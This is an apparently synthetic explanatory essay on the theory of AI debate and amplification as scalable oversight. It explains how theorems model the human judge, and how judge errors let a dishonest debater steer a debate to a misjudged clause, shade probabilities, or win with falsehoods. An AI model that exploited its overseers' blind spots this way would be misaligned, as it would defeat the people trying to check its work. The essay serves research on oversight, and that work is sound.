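# How debate and amplification theory models the human judge, and what happens to the guarantees when the judge errs

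## What a model of the judge is, and what completeness and soundness promise

Debate and amplification are two proposed methods for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for a person to check directly. In both methods, a human still sets the standard of correctness but answers only small questions. The mathematical theory of both comes mostly from computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require. Nobody can prove a theorem about an actual person, so every theorem in this field replaces the person with a mathematical object, called the model of the judge. It might be an algorithm with limited running time or a black box that answers yes or no. The choice of model determines which mistakes the human can make in the theory, and in the earliest theorems the human makes none.

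### Debate and amplification

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game for two AI debaters and one human judge. Both debaters see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then names a winner. For example, if the question is where to go on holiday, the first debater might say Alaska and the second Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of argument to a point that a person can settle, rather than compare everything about the two places. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as empirical.

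In amplification, as *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes it, a human who faces a hard question writes easier subquestions, copies of an AI system answer them, and the human combines the answers. Unlike in debate, no AI argues against another. A human comparing two designs for a city's transit system might ask about costs, usefulness and risks, each of which can be split further. This splitting is called decomposition, and a question that the human answers directly, without splitting it, is a leaf question. Training then teaches the AI to imitate the combined answers, so in the next round the copies are slightly better and the human can manage slightly harder questions with their help. The only standard for a good answer is the way the human splits questions and combines the answers. The method therefore works only if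 a human coordinating several copies does better than one copy alone. The paper's experiments could not test this, because a hand-written algorithm played the human.

### A contract with 1,000 clauses

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, motivate their theory with a language model that drafts a law or a contract, and they note that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. A simplified version of this example illustrates most of the theory. An AI delivers a contract of 1,000 clauses and claims that all of them are acceptable, so a single unacceptable clause makes the claim false. Human judgement determines whether a clause is acceptable, and a human can judge one clause at a time.

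Suppose exactly one of the contract's thousand clauses is bad. A human who reads clauses at random, without repeats, must read 950 of them to have a 95% chance of coming across it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to a conference schedule, where checking one of J requirements at random exposes a conflict with probability at least 1/J. For the contract, that probability is one in a thousand.

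A debate can do much better. The AI defends the contract, an opposing AI names the clause it considers bad, and the human reads that clause. If 1,000 clauses are too many to survey, the opponent can first pick a block of 100, then a block of ten within it, then a clause, and the human still reads only one. Amplification would use the same tree differently. The human asks ten copies of the AI about 100 clauses each, each of those questions splits into ten questions about ten clauses each, and those split into questions about single clauses. The full tree has 1,000 leaf questions, but each step of combining answers involves only ten of them.

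### The two promises

The formal definition comes from the 2023 paper of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Write L for the set of inputs to which the right answer is yes, so that a contract x belongs to L when all its clauses are acceptable. Debater A argues that x is in L and debater B argues that it is not. The verifier V is the procedure that runs the protocol, consults the judge where the rules call for it, and outputs 1 to accept or 0 to reject. The protocol decides L with completeness c and soundness s, where 1 ≥ c > 1/2 > s ≥ 0, if two conditions hold:

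- **Completeness.** If x is in L and A plays the honest strategy, then V accepts with probability at least c, whatever B does.
- **Soundness.** If x is not in L and B plays the honest strategy, then V accepts with probability at most s, whatever A does.

A good protocol has a high c and a low s. A protocol with "soundness 2/5", for example, may accept a false claim two times in five. The dishonest side may use unlimited computing time, while the honest side must work within a fixed limit.

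The probabilities are over the chance events inside one run, such as coin flips and variation in the judge's answers, rather than over questions, so the bounds hold for each contract separately. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proves a weaker form of soundness, which holds only on average over a distribution of questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) later recovered a guarantee for every question. An average failure rate of 1% could mean a small risk with every contract, or certain failure with one kind of contract that makes up 1% of the total.

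When completeness fails, the verifier rejects a good contract, and if the debate is part of training, the AI is penalized for an honest answer. When soundness fails, the verifier accepts a falsehood, so somebody signs a bad contract and training rewards the AI that defended it. Most of the literature treats accepting a falsehood as the worse outcome. Irving and colleagues call honest ignorance fine and successful lies potentially disastrous, and the 2025 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues is designed to reject true claims whose only available arguments are too sensitive to the exact probabilities of their parts. But completeness still matters, because a verifier that rejected every contract would never accept a falsehood and would be useless.

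### The human as oracle and the human as verifier

In complexity theory, an oracle is a black box that answers each of an algorithm's questions in a single step. The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues represents human judgement by an oracle O that takes a question and returns 0 or 1, and represents the task by a machine M, which stands for a set of instructions in ordinary language. For the contract, M asks O about each of the 1,000 clauses and outputs yes if every answer is yes. The verifier is a separate procedure that takes far less work because it consults O about only a few clauses. It carries out its own steps without mistakes. The debaters consult O too, but they do so by predicting what a human would say, so only the verifier's questions require human labour.

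Li and colleagues describe all earlier theoretical work on debate as treating human judgement as a black-box oracle. This description fits the later papers, but it fits the 2018 proposal a little loosely, because the human there is an algorithm that reads the debate and returns the verdict.

The human can also be the verifier. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, a person questions a single AI system, chooses what to check, checks it and decides when the evidence is sufficient. This person can make mistakes, such as misreading a line or comparing the wrong two entries.

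The same mistake has quite different consequences depending on whether the human is the verifier or the oracle. Suppose clause 412 lets the other party cancel without notice, and the human reads it as harmless every time. If the human is the verifier, the human has checked the clause incorrectly, but the truth about the clause does not change. If the human is the oracle, O answers yes about clause 412, M outputs yes, and the contract belongs to L by definition. Completeness then requires the protocol to accept the contract, so the theorem still holds even though the contract is bad for the client. Zhang and colleagues say that human judgements define what is correct in the oracle-based analyses, so these models have no separate standard by which the judge could be wrong.

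### The ground-truth oracle

Defining judge error requires a second oracle. Let H be the actual human and O* the ground-truth oracle, an imagined black box that always gives the right answer. The human errs on a question z when H(z) differs from O*(z). If H accepts a bad clause, the verifier may accept a false claim, and if H rejects a good clause, the verifier may fail to accept a true one. Guarantees proved about H carry over to the truth only where M gives the same output with H as with O*.

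The term "ground-truth oracle" can mislead, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues use it in the 2025 paper for the human-judgement oracle itself, so H and O* are the same by assumption. Other models distinguish the two. Zhang and colleagues use a fixed map that labels each statement true or false, which neither the human nor the AI can query during the review. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters who have to learn the right answers from the judge's verdicts over many rounds. Each round has a true answer that the debaters never see, and in one version of the model up to k rounds may have corrupted verdicts.

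Outside the theorems, the agreement between H and O* has to be argued for. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument a developer might make that a system trained by debate is safe. One of its key assumptions is "good human input", which means that human answers reward correct claims reliably enough on the questions humans actually get. A post from the UK AI Security Institute, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, makes this more exact by supposing that the human is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. A commenter objected that no experiment could establish ε, since nobody has the right answers to many of the questions. The reply was that in some cases a team of experts with more time will give more accurate answers, which allows a partial estimate. So the ground-truth oracle is mainly a device for stating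 theorems, and human answers can only occasionally be measured against it.

### Random error, systematic error and repetition

A random error is independent each time someone asks the question. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) assumes that the oracle's responses are independent of one another, even when the same query is repeated. If a human judges clause 412 correctly with probability 0.9 on each independent reading, the majority of three readings is correct with probability 0.972.

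A systematic error recurs each time a question, or a kind of question, comes up. Irving and colleagues give the example of belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. Asking again does not correct such an error, even if the answers vary. For example, a human who gets clause 412 right with probability only 0.3 on each independent reading will give varied answers, but the majority over many readings will be wrong. The post on systematic errors concludes that more samples can remove noise, but where the human is reliably wrong, the procedure has to ask different questions.

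The same reasoning applies to whole debates. The main theorem of the 2023 paper for judges whose answers vary gives c = 3/5 and s = 2/5, which on its own is hardly better than a coin. But one can run the protocol many times and take the majority verdict. If each run is independently right with probability 3/5, the majority is right with these probabilities:

| Independent runs | Majority verdict is right |
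|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.65 |
| 11 | 0.75 |
| 101 | 0.98 |

With 1,001 runs, the chance of a wrong majority is below one in 100 million. The error rates are the same for a false claim, where 101 runs cut the chance of acceptance from 0.40 to 0.02. Because repetition reduces error this way, theorists are content with any constant gap between c and s. The definition puts 1/2 between them so that a simple majority can separate true claims from false ones. If a protocol accepted true claims with probability 0.9 and false ones with probability 0.6, a majority over many runs would accept both. Repetition does require more human labour, since 101 runs use 101 times as many judgements.

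All of this depends on the runs being independent. Suppose a protocol is always right on 60% of contracts and always wrong on the other 40%, because those contain a type of clause that the judge misreads every time. Someone who ran it once on each of many contracts would measure the same success rate of 3/5, and 101 runs per contract would not change that rate. This protocol does not have completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5, because its chance of a right verdict is zero on the contracts it gets wrong.

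Real judges lie between these cases. A person who rereads a clause after five minutes remembers the first answer, so the second reading is not independent. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, suggest rephrasing the question, or asking several people and taking the majority, which helps to the extent that people do not share the same mistake. There is also reason to expect the errors that remain in AI oversight to be the recurring kind. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that, in research done by AI agents, training pressure removes the mistakes that reviewers catch, so the remaining ones cluster where reviewers are least likely to look or to understand what they see.

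## The judge who never errs

The first theorems about debate limit the judge's time or how much the judge sees, and assume that the judge makes no mistakes within those limits. Later theorems use the human's answers to define what counts as correct, which also rules out mistakes. Neither kind of theorem gives a guarantee when the judge is wrong about a clause.

### A judge with limited time

Irving and colleagues replace the human with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. The algorithm reads the question and the whole debate and returns one bit. With this judge and debaters who have unlimited computing power, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. This result is usually called DEBATE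 = PSPACE.

Each statement the debaters add lets the same judge settle harder questions. A judge working alone can settle only what the judge can compute. If debater A may supply one statement x, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as whether a sudoku has a solution. If debater B may then reply with y, A wins only by finding an x that the judge would accept after any reply B could make.

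| Statements in the debate | A wins when | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | the judge accepts the question as it stands | P |
| One | there is an x that the judge accepts | NP |
| Two | there is an x that the judge accepts whatever reply y B makes | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many | the same pattern continues, with A and B alternating | PSPACE |

The last row relies on a textbook theorem that every PSPACE problem has an equivalent formula of this alternating kind. The proof uses repeated halving. A computation with 100 bits of memory can pass through at most 2¹⁰⁰ states, about 10³⁰, before it starts to repeat. Nobody could check that many steps, but A can state what the memory contains halfway through. If A's final result is false, at least one of the two halves contains an error, and B says which. After 100 halvings a single step remains, and the judge checks it. Debate of this kind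 cannot solve problems outside PSPACE, because a machine with polynomial memory can work out who wins by trying the possible statements one branch at a time and reusing its memory.

Irving and colleagues illustrate halving with counting primes. Suppose A claims there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, when there are 18. A must split every disputed count between the two halves of the range, and B points to the half where the count is wrong.

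| Disputed claim | A's split | B points to |
|---|---|---|
| 19 primes in 1–64 | 11 + 8 | 33–64 |
| 8 primes in 33–64 | 4 + 4 | 49–64 |
| 4 primes in 49–64 | 1 + 3 | 57–64 |
| 3 primes in 57–64 | 2 + 1 | 57–60 |
| 2 primes in 57–60 | 1 + 1 | 57–58 |
| 1 prime in 57–58 | 1 + 0 | 57 |

The judge checks six small sums, sees that 57 is 3 × 19, and rules against A. About 1,000 halvings would settle the count up to a 300-digit number.

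Now suppose the judge believes that 57 is prime. A debater who claims 19 then wins and one who claims 18 loses, because B can keep disputing the half that contains 57 until A has to say that 57 is not prime. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees only that for each PSPACE problem one can choose a polynomial-time judge who makes the debate come out right. A judge who takes 57 for a prime is the right judge for a different problem, in which 57 counts as prime.

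Irving and colleagues call the complexity result an analogy. They take it to indicate that above some threshold of judging ability, only the strength of the AI systems limits debate, and they leave open whether humans are above that threshold. Their main worry is belief bias. A debate follows a single line of argument, so if one debater opens with a falsehood that the human already believes, the other may need to argue from premises that both debaters accept but the human does not. The paper's suggested remedies include giving more weight to people who judge well, training judges, and identifying the kinds of question that people judge badly. It also cites a finding that people score higher on science tests when asked what is known rather than what they believe.

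Irving and colleagues are also unsure whether people can follow the arguments. In one of their examples, the debaters dispute a proof thousands of pages long until only one inference is left, about whether a certain "free functor" is unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is could still check that the conclusion follows from three statements both sides accept. But a debater might slip in a step that only looks logical. A judge might also be able to keep only three statements in mind out of a hundred. In theory such a judge is good enough, just as a beginner can referee a game of Go by checking each move against the rules and counting the final score, but Irving and colleagues expect that real people working this way could make more mistakes.

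### How much of the debate the judge must read

The judge in DEBATE = PSPACE may have to read a very long transcript. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how much of it a judge really needs. Their measure, Debate Query Complexity or DQC, is the smallest number of bits that a verifier must read, from the input and the transcript together, in a protocol where the debater on the right side can always force the right verdict. The length of the debate itself does not count. Their main theorem, for functions f of n input bits, is

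PSPACE/poly = { f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n) }.

The "/poly" means that the machine also gets a hint of polynomial length, which is the same for all inputs of a given size. So anything debate can decide with an efficient verifier, it can decide with a number of queries that grows only as the logarithm of the input's length.

The proof uses cross-examination. Suppose a circuit of m simple logic gates computes the answer. One debater writes down the value of every gate, and the other names one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. The verifier reads log₂ m bits to identify the gate and three more for its value and two inputs, a total of log₂ m + 3, then checks whether the value follows from the inputs. For the contract of 1,000 clauses, if each clause already had a correct bit recording whether it was acceptable, a circuit of 999 gates could combine them. The verifier would then read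 13 bits, ten of them only to identify the gate.

The proof of the general theorem applies the same trick to the judge. A polynomial-time judge is a computation, so one debater writes out every step the judge would take on reading the full debate, and the other points to one faulty step.

No protocol can do much better. A verifier who reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can reach fewer than 2^ℓ different positions across all possible runs. If the answer depends on all n input bits, the verifier must be able to reach every one, so ℓ must be at least log₂ n. For a million bits that is about 20, the figure Brown-Cohen and colleagues give for the human's workload. It is a little optimistic as a general figure, because the construction uses log₂ m + 3 queries, where m is the size of the judge's circuit. A circuit with a trillion gates would need 43 queries. A verifier who tosses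 coins and may be wrong a third of the time still needs at least log₂ n − 3 queries, or 17 for a million bits.

The verifier in this model never misreads a bit or misapplies the logic table. Each of its queries only looks up a bit that is already there, unlike the questions a human answers about clauses. The paper leaves open how many queries a protocol would need if some required human value judgements.

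### A judge who sees only a few facts

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, limit how much the judge sees. In their "feature debate", the world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the question asks for some function of them. Both debaters know all the values. Each gives an answer, and then they take turns revealing N features each. They cannot lie about a feature, because the judge could check it. The judge then computes the expected answer by Bayes' rule from the correct prior probabilities, and the debater whose answer is closer to it does better.

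If the question depends on at most N features, the true answer wins, because either debater alone can reveal all of them. With N + 1 relevant features, this is no longer guaranteed, and in the worst case the debate ends with the most wrong answer possible.

The contract shows how this happens. Suppose a short contract has 20 clauses, each equally likely to be good or bad, and all 20 are good. Each debater may reveal nine facts. The honest debater reveals nine good clauses, and the opponent reveals facts unrelated to the contract. The judge then knows nothing about the other 11 clauses and puts the probability that all are good at 1 in 2,048. The judge has calculated correctly but is almost certain, wrongly, that the contract has a bad clause. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side needs a much longer argument than the other.

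They describe two other ways debate can fail. If the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of features equal 1, the judge can learn nothing until the last feature is revealed, or can swing from near certainty of one answer to near certainty of the other at every turn. A dishonest debater can also stall by revealing an unlikely problem that the honest debater can answer only by using a turn to reveal an equally unlikely fix. With the right kind of question, the honest debater needs several turns to answer one such move.

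Independent pieces of evidence are easier to handle because their weights, measured as log-odds, add up. But a judge who hears only some of the evidence can still get the answer wrong. Suppose the judge starts from even odds, five arguments of weight 1 favour a claim, and two arguments of weight 2 oppose it. All the evidence together gives 5 − 4 = 1, a probability of 0.73 that the claim is true. If each side may present only two arguments, the total is 2 − 4 = −2, a probability of 0.12. Kovařík and Carey do prove that, if later features matter less and less in a known way, the error shrinks as the debate gets longer.

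The judge in this model is less perfect than described, because it treats the revealed features as if nobody had selected them. Kovařík and Carey also propose studying a biased judge, who starts from wrong prior probabilities. They warn that with such a judge, failures they prove only for worst-case worlds might become the norm, but they do not work out that case. They advise swapping the order in which the debaters speak. If the scores change a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

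The problem of the unfair question doesn't arise in DEBATE = PSPACE because a debater can make a single claim about many things, such as "The first 500 clauses are all good", and B can challenge it. Feature debate doesn't allow such claims, so establishing something about 1,000 clauses takes 1,000 turns.

### When the human's answers define correctness

The 2018 theorem needs debaters with unlimited computing power. The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues removes that requirement for the honest side. Two of its theorems concern a human-judgement oracle O that always gives the same answer to the same question. If the instructions M take T steps and S bits of memory to carry out with O's help, then there is a debate protocol with completeness 1 and soundness 0. In this protocol, the honest debater needs about T log T steps, the verifier needs about S log T, and the number of questions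 to the human does not grow with T.

The protocol is the halving procedure again. For the contract, M reads the clauses in order and stores only its position and whether it has found a bad clause. A says that M has found no bad clause by clause 500. B, who can also run M by predicting the human's answers, says which half contains the mistake. After about ten rounds one clause remains, and the verifier asks the human about it. If the contract is good, A can give the true halfway state every time and wins against any opponent. If it is bad, at least one half of every false claim is false, so B can always pick a false half until a single step remains, and that step fails the check.

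In the halving protocol, the verifier reads M's entire memory at every round. This is quick for the contract but slow for a task such as a literature review, where M keeps notes on every study. The second theorem uses cross-examination to avoid reading the entire memory. A writes out the whole transcript of M's work, B names one step, and the verifier reads only the parts of the transcript that this step depends on. The verifier may question separate copies of A that cannot see each other's answers, which makes it hard for A to change its story after hearing B's objection. The verifier's time then grows with the length of a single question to the human, times log T, and no longer depends on S. A may also propose and argue for its own plan, and the same protocol checks the argument.

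Debate is limited by how much work the debaters can do. The honest debater has to work through an entire transcript of length T, which a human could in principle check step by step. Li and colleagues point out that if an argument splits into q subclaims at each of d levels, the human still answers only one question, but the debaters' work grows as q^d. With ten subclaims at each of 12 levels, q^d is a trillion.

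### Why the theorem has to hold for any black box

The theorem IP = PSPACE, known since the early 1990s, shows that a single untrusted prover (here, the AI) can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true PSPACE statement without an opponent, and has almost no chance of convincing it of a false one. But the proof turns the computation into a polynomial and has the verifier evaluate it at random numbers far from 0 and 1, which requires access to the computation's inner workings. A person who can say whether clause 412 is acceptable can't judge a clause whose letters have been replaced by large random numbers. Li and colleagues write that one would need to be able to "read the code" of human judgement to use this method.

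A theorem relativizes if it remains true when all the parties get access to the same black box, whatever the box contains. The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues notes that IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem do not relativize, because both become false when computations can consult certain black boxes. Under the PCP theorem, a reader can test a suitably rewritten proof by looking at three random bits. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) adds that MIP = NEXP, an even stronger theorem about several provers who cannot communicate, does not relativize either.

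Chen and colleagues report a 2025 result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan showing that no single-prover method can relativize for every computation. In the contract example, a lone prover has no reason to reveal the one bad clause, as an opponent would, so the verifier must again have the human read nearly all 1,000. DEBATE = PSPACE does relativize, because halving doesn't require looking inside a step until only one is left, and if that step is a question to the black box, the verifier asks it.

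Chen and colleagues quote the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team as saying that an interactive proof must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. Nobody has a formula for human judgement, so a theorem that needs one cannot apply to a human. This argument is strong but limited, and Chen and colleagues look for exceptions among computations whose output stays the same when a few answers are wrong.

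### The answer reached with the human's judgements

In the proofs of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the oracle O can be any function from questions to yes or no, so the theorems also hold for an oracle that makes mistakes. M(H) is the answer that M reaches with the actual human's judgements, H, and M(O*) is the answer it reaches with the ground-truth oracle, O*. When O is H, the protocol accepts exactly when M(H) is yes, still with completeness 1 and soundness 0, but the proof establishes no relation between M(H) and M(O*).

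A cleverer protocol could not supply the connection between the human's answers and the truth. Imagine two worlds in which the human gives the same answers to every question. Clause 412 is harmless in the first world and dangerous in the second, but the human approves it in both. All the other clauses are good in both. In the second world, an AI defending the contract can repeat word for word what an honest AI would say in the first. The verifier's decision depends only on the debate and the human's answers, and completeness requires it to accept the contract in the first world no matter what the opponent says. It therefore accepts the contract in the second world too. To tell the worlds apart, one has to assume something about how the human's answers relate to the truth, for instance that people who miss a dangerous clause will recognize it when somebody rewords it.

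In these theorems, "honest" also has a different meaning: an honest debater is one that follows the protocol. When the protocol puts a question to the oracle, the debater must give the oracle's answer, which in training means the AI's prediction of what a human would say. So if an AI knows that clause 412 is dangerous, but also knows that the human will approve it, the honest strategy is to report the clause as acceptable.

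One of the four key claims in the safety case by Buhl and colleagues is that, once training has come close to an equilibrium of the debate game, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases. A debate theorem can support this claim when "mistake" is defined by the human's answers. To show that actual mistakes are rare, the developer also needs good human input, which the safety case treats as a separate assumption.

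### Steering to a misjudged clause

In the contract example, a small error rate in the human can produce a much larger one in the debate. Suppose all 1,000 clauses are good, but the human mistakes clause 88, an ordinary clause about liability, for a trap. A person who read one clause at random would hit this mistake one time in a thousand. In the debate, B names clause 88, the human rejects it, and the true claim loses every time. B can find the one clause the human misjudges just as it can find one bad clause among a thousand. The soundness guarantee even ensures that the attack succeeds, because the contract is bad relative to H and B wins by following the honest strategy.

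The opposite mistake lets a false claim through, as with clause 412, because B has no clause to name that the human would reject.

| Contract | Human's mistake | True answer, M(O*) | Verdict, M(H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clauses good | Rejects clause 88 | Accept | Reject |
| Only clause 412 bad | Approves clause 412 | Reject | Accept |
| Clauses 412 and 700 bad | Approves clause 412 | Reject | Reject |

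In the last row the debate gets the right answer, because B can name clause 700. The debate approves a bad contract only if the human wrongly approves every bad clause in it, but it rejects a good contract if the human would wrongly reject even one clause. If the human misjudges one clause in 1,000, and these mistakes are fixed and independent across clauses, about 63% of good contracts contain at least one clause that the human would wrongly reject, and the debate rejects all of these contracts. With one misjudged clause in 10,000, it would still reject about 10% of good contracts.

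The danger reverses when the claim is about some clause instead of every clause. Suppose A claims that some clause gives the client the right to cancel, so that A now chooses which clause to defend. If no clause gives that right, but the human misreads one as doing so, A names that clause and the false claim wins with certainty. In general, the debater who chooses where the argument goes can exploit the human's mistakes. That debater is the critic when the claim is about every clause and the defender when it is about some clause. A longer debate alternates between the two kinds of claim, which gives both debaters chances to choose where the argument goes.

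Some tasks depend less on single answers. Li and colleagues consider a claim that holds if a majority of published papers support it. Say there are 99 papers, 66 of them support the claim, and the human wrongly rejects one of the 66. Then M(H) counts 65 and M(O*) counts 66, so both return yes. It would take at least 17 wrong rejections to change the result. But the debate's verdict is correct only if A repeats the human's mistake about the disputed paper. If A lists all 66, B can point to the one the human rejects, and A loses even though the claim and the list are both correct. If A lists only the other 65, A wins.

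Steering also showed up in the one experiment that Irving and colleagues ran in 2018. They trained an image classifier to recognize handwritten digits from six pixels and used it as the judge. With randomly chosen pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When two AI debaters, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. Debate made this weak judge much more accurate, but it also changed the pattern of errors. With random pixels, the mistakes were spread fairly widely over the digits, while the lies that succeeded in debate were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this was partly because debaters could reveal only pixels with ink in them, and the best evidence against an 8 is often a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. Each side chose three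 of the pixels, so the liar could not settle the outcome with a single choice, the way B can with clause 88.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that the verifier's oracle is likely to be flawed in practice. Their theorem for answers that vary at random deals with part of the problem. They left open whether debate can still verify some class of computations if the oracle is wrong on an arbitrary set of questions of limited size, and whether it can if the oracle is wrong on a randomly chosen set.

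## The judge whose answers vary at random

Two lawyers may disagree about the same clause, and one lawyer may read it differently on different days. The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues allows for this with a second model of the judge, the stochastic oracle. Each question has a fixed probability of getting a yes, and the oracle answers each query at random with that probability, independently of its earlier answers. For example, if 90% of a large pool of lawyers would approve clause 412, and each query goes to a lawyer picked at random, the probability is 0.9, even if no lawyer ever changes their mind.

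When the judge's answers vary, the instructions M may accept a contract on one run and reject it on the next. The paper therefore defines the right answer by how often M accepts. A contract is in L if M accepts it with probability above 2/3, and outside L if that probability is below 1/3. The theorem applies only if every contract falls into one of these two groups.

Simple instructions can fail this test. Suppose M asks one lawyer about each of the 1,000 clauses and accepts only if all the answers are yes. If lawyers approve good clauses with probability 0.999, M accepts a flawless contract with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.37, so the contract falls in neither group. M can avoid this by asking 11 lawyers about each clause and taking the majority answer. Even if each lawyer is right with probability only 0.9, M then accepts a flawless contract with probability 0.74 and almost never accepts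 one with a bad clause.

### One run of the protocol

When the human's answers are fixed, B can catch A by pointing to an answer that the human would not give. This no longer works when answers vary. If 30% of lawyers would approve a clause, yes is a possible answer, and A could write down yes for every such clause without ever writing anything impossible. The protocol therefore makes A state a probability and leaves the answer to chance. The debaters go through M step by step, and each step has up to four parts:

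1. A states the probability that the next bit of M's transcript is 1. For ordinary bookkeeping this is 0 or 1. For a question to the human, it is the probability that the human answers yes.
2. A copy of A and a copy of B, which cannot see each other's answers, each supply a number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two numbers and drops any whole part. If the result is no greater than A's probability, the next bit is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
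3. B either lets the run continue or aborts it.
4. If B aborts, the verifier puts the disputed question to the human r times and compares the share of yes answers with A's probability. A loses if the two differ by 1/(4d) or more, and wins otherwise. The numbers r and d depend on how sensitive M is.

If B never aborts, the last bit of the transcript is the verdict.

Suppose A states 0.75 and the two numbers are 0.62 and 0.81. They add up to 1.43. Dropping the whole number leaves 0.43, which is below 0.75, so the bit is 1. As long as one debater picks its number uniformly at random, the remainder is also uniform, whatever the other picks, so neither debater can rig the bit alone. B may abort after seeing the bit, but a dishonest B gains little from this, because if A estimated the probability accurately, the check goes in A's favour at least 98% of the time.

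Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher's plan, which serves as M, is to search the literature, leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomized trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and analyse the results statistically. Whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of judgement, so the oracle decides it. Suppose A leaves out a study and states that a person would see a flaw in it with probability 3/4. B aborts, and the question goes to human raters. A wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4. If every rater saw the flaw, A would lose even though they all agreed with leaving the study out, because A has to predict the share of people who see the flaw.

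### Small errors over many steps

No finite sample can show that a probability is exactly right, so the check has to tolerate small differences. This lets A shift every probability slightly in its own favour. Over T steps, errors of order 1/T can add up to a large change in the verdict.

Under the instructions that ask once about each clause and require 1,000 approvals, M accepts a contract with probability 0.14 if lawyers approve each clause with probability 0.998, so the right verdict is to reject. But if A states 0.9995 for every clause, the coin flips produce 1,000 approvals with probability 0.61, even though each statement is off by only 0.0015.

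The theorem therefore limits how sensitive M may be. M is K-Lipschitz at an oracle O if, for every other oracle O′,

max over x of |P[M(x) = 1 with O] − P[M(x) = 1 with O′]| ≤ K × max over z of |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|.

In other words, if no answer's probability changes by more than 0.01, M's chance of accepting changes by at most 0.01K.

Instructions to pick one clause at random and ask about it have K = 1, because their chance of accepting is the average approval probability over the clauses, and an average cannot change by more than the largest change in the values being averaged. Instructions that require all 1,000 approvals have K of about 1,000. If lawyers are certain to approve every clause, lowering each approval probability by 0.00001 lowers M's chance of accepting by about 0.01.

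A low K can make M useless for the task. For example, a contract with one disastrous clause and 999 good ones passes the random-clause test 999 times in 1,000. The version with 11 lawyers per clause is a better compromise because it catches a single bad clause, and its K is only about 15 if each lawyer is right with probability 0.9.

Li and colleagues, in whose model the judge's answers are fixed, defend a similar restriction. If a claim rests on the support of 50 out of 99 papers, one mistaken paper overturns it. They argue that one should be very suspicious of an argument this sensitive if each step relies on fuzzy human judgement.

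### The theorem and its cost

Theorem 6.2 of the 2023 paper covers any K-Lipschitz M that runs for T steps and asks questions of length l. The protocol decides L with completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5. Leaving out constant factors, the costs are:

| Party | Cost |
|---|---|
| Honest debater | K²T log T steps |
| Verifier | K² + l log T steps |
| Human | K² answers |

The theorem is attractive because T does not appear in the last row. But a person who carried out M by hand would answer at most T questions, so debate saves human work only if K² grows more slowly than T. Any M that runs for T steps is K-Lipschitz for some K of order T, so the theorem applies even to the most sensitive instructions, but checking them could take on the order of T² answers. In slides for a talk on the paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues informally described the result as a constant number of human judgements for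 any problem that a probabilistic algorithm can solve, but the theorem gives a constant number only when K is constant.

The protocol uses d = 150K, rounded up, and r = 192d² ln 100. For K = 1, d is 150, and the verifier would have to put the same question to people r times, or about 20 million, to settle one disputed step.

| Instructions M | Judgements needed to carry out M by hand | K | Samples in one check |
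|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about one random clause | 1 | 1 | 20 million |
| Ask 11 lawyers about each clause, require a majority for every clause | 11,000 | about 15 | 4.5 billion |
| Ask once about each clause, require more than 500 approvals | 1,000 | about 25 | 12 billion |
| Ask once about each clause, require 1,000 approvals | 1,000 | about 1,000 | 20 trillion |

In every row, carrying out M by hand takes far less human work than debate. With these constants, debate saves work only if M needs more than about 20 million × K² judgements. For comparison, the faultless verifier in the 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues reads only 13 recorded bits for a contract of this length.

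The two middle rows behave differently as the contract gets longer. A bare majority over clauses is most sensitive when opinion on them is evenly split. Its K is then about 0.8 times the square root of the number of clauses, which is just too large for debate to save any human work. When M asks several lawyers about each clause, it needs more lawyers per clause as the contract grows, but K grows only with the logarithm of the number of clauses, so debate would save human work on a long enough contract.

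The figure of 20 million owes a lot to the convenience of the proof. Soundness comes from adding up four ways in which the verifier might accept a false claim:

- M itself accepts with probability at most 1/3.
- Shading that is too slight for B to catch reliably adds at most K/d, or 1/150.
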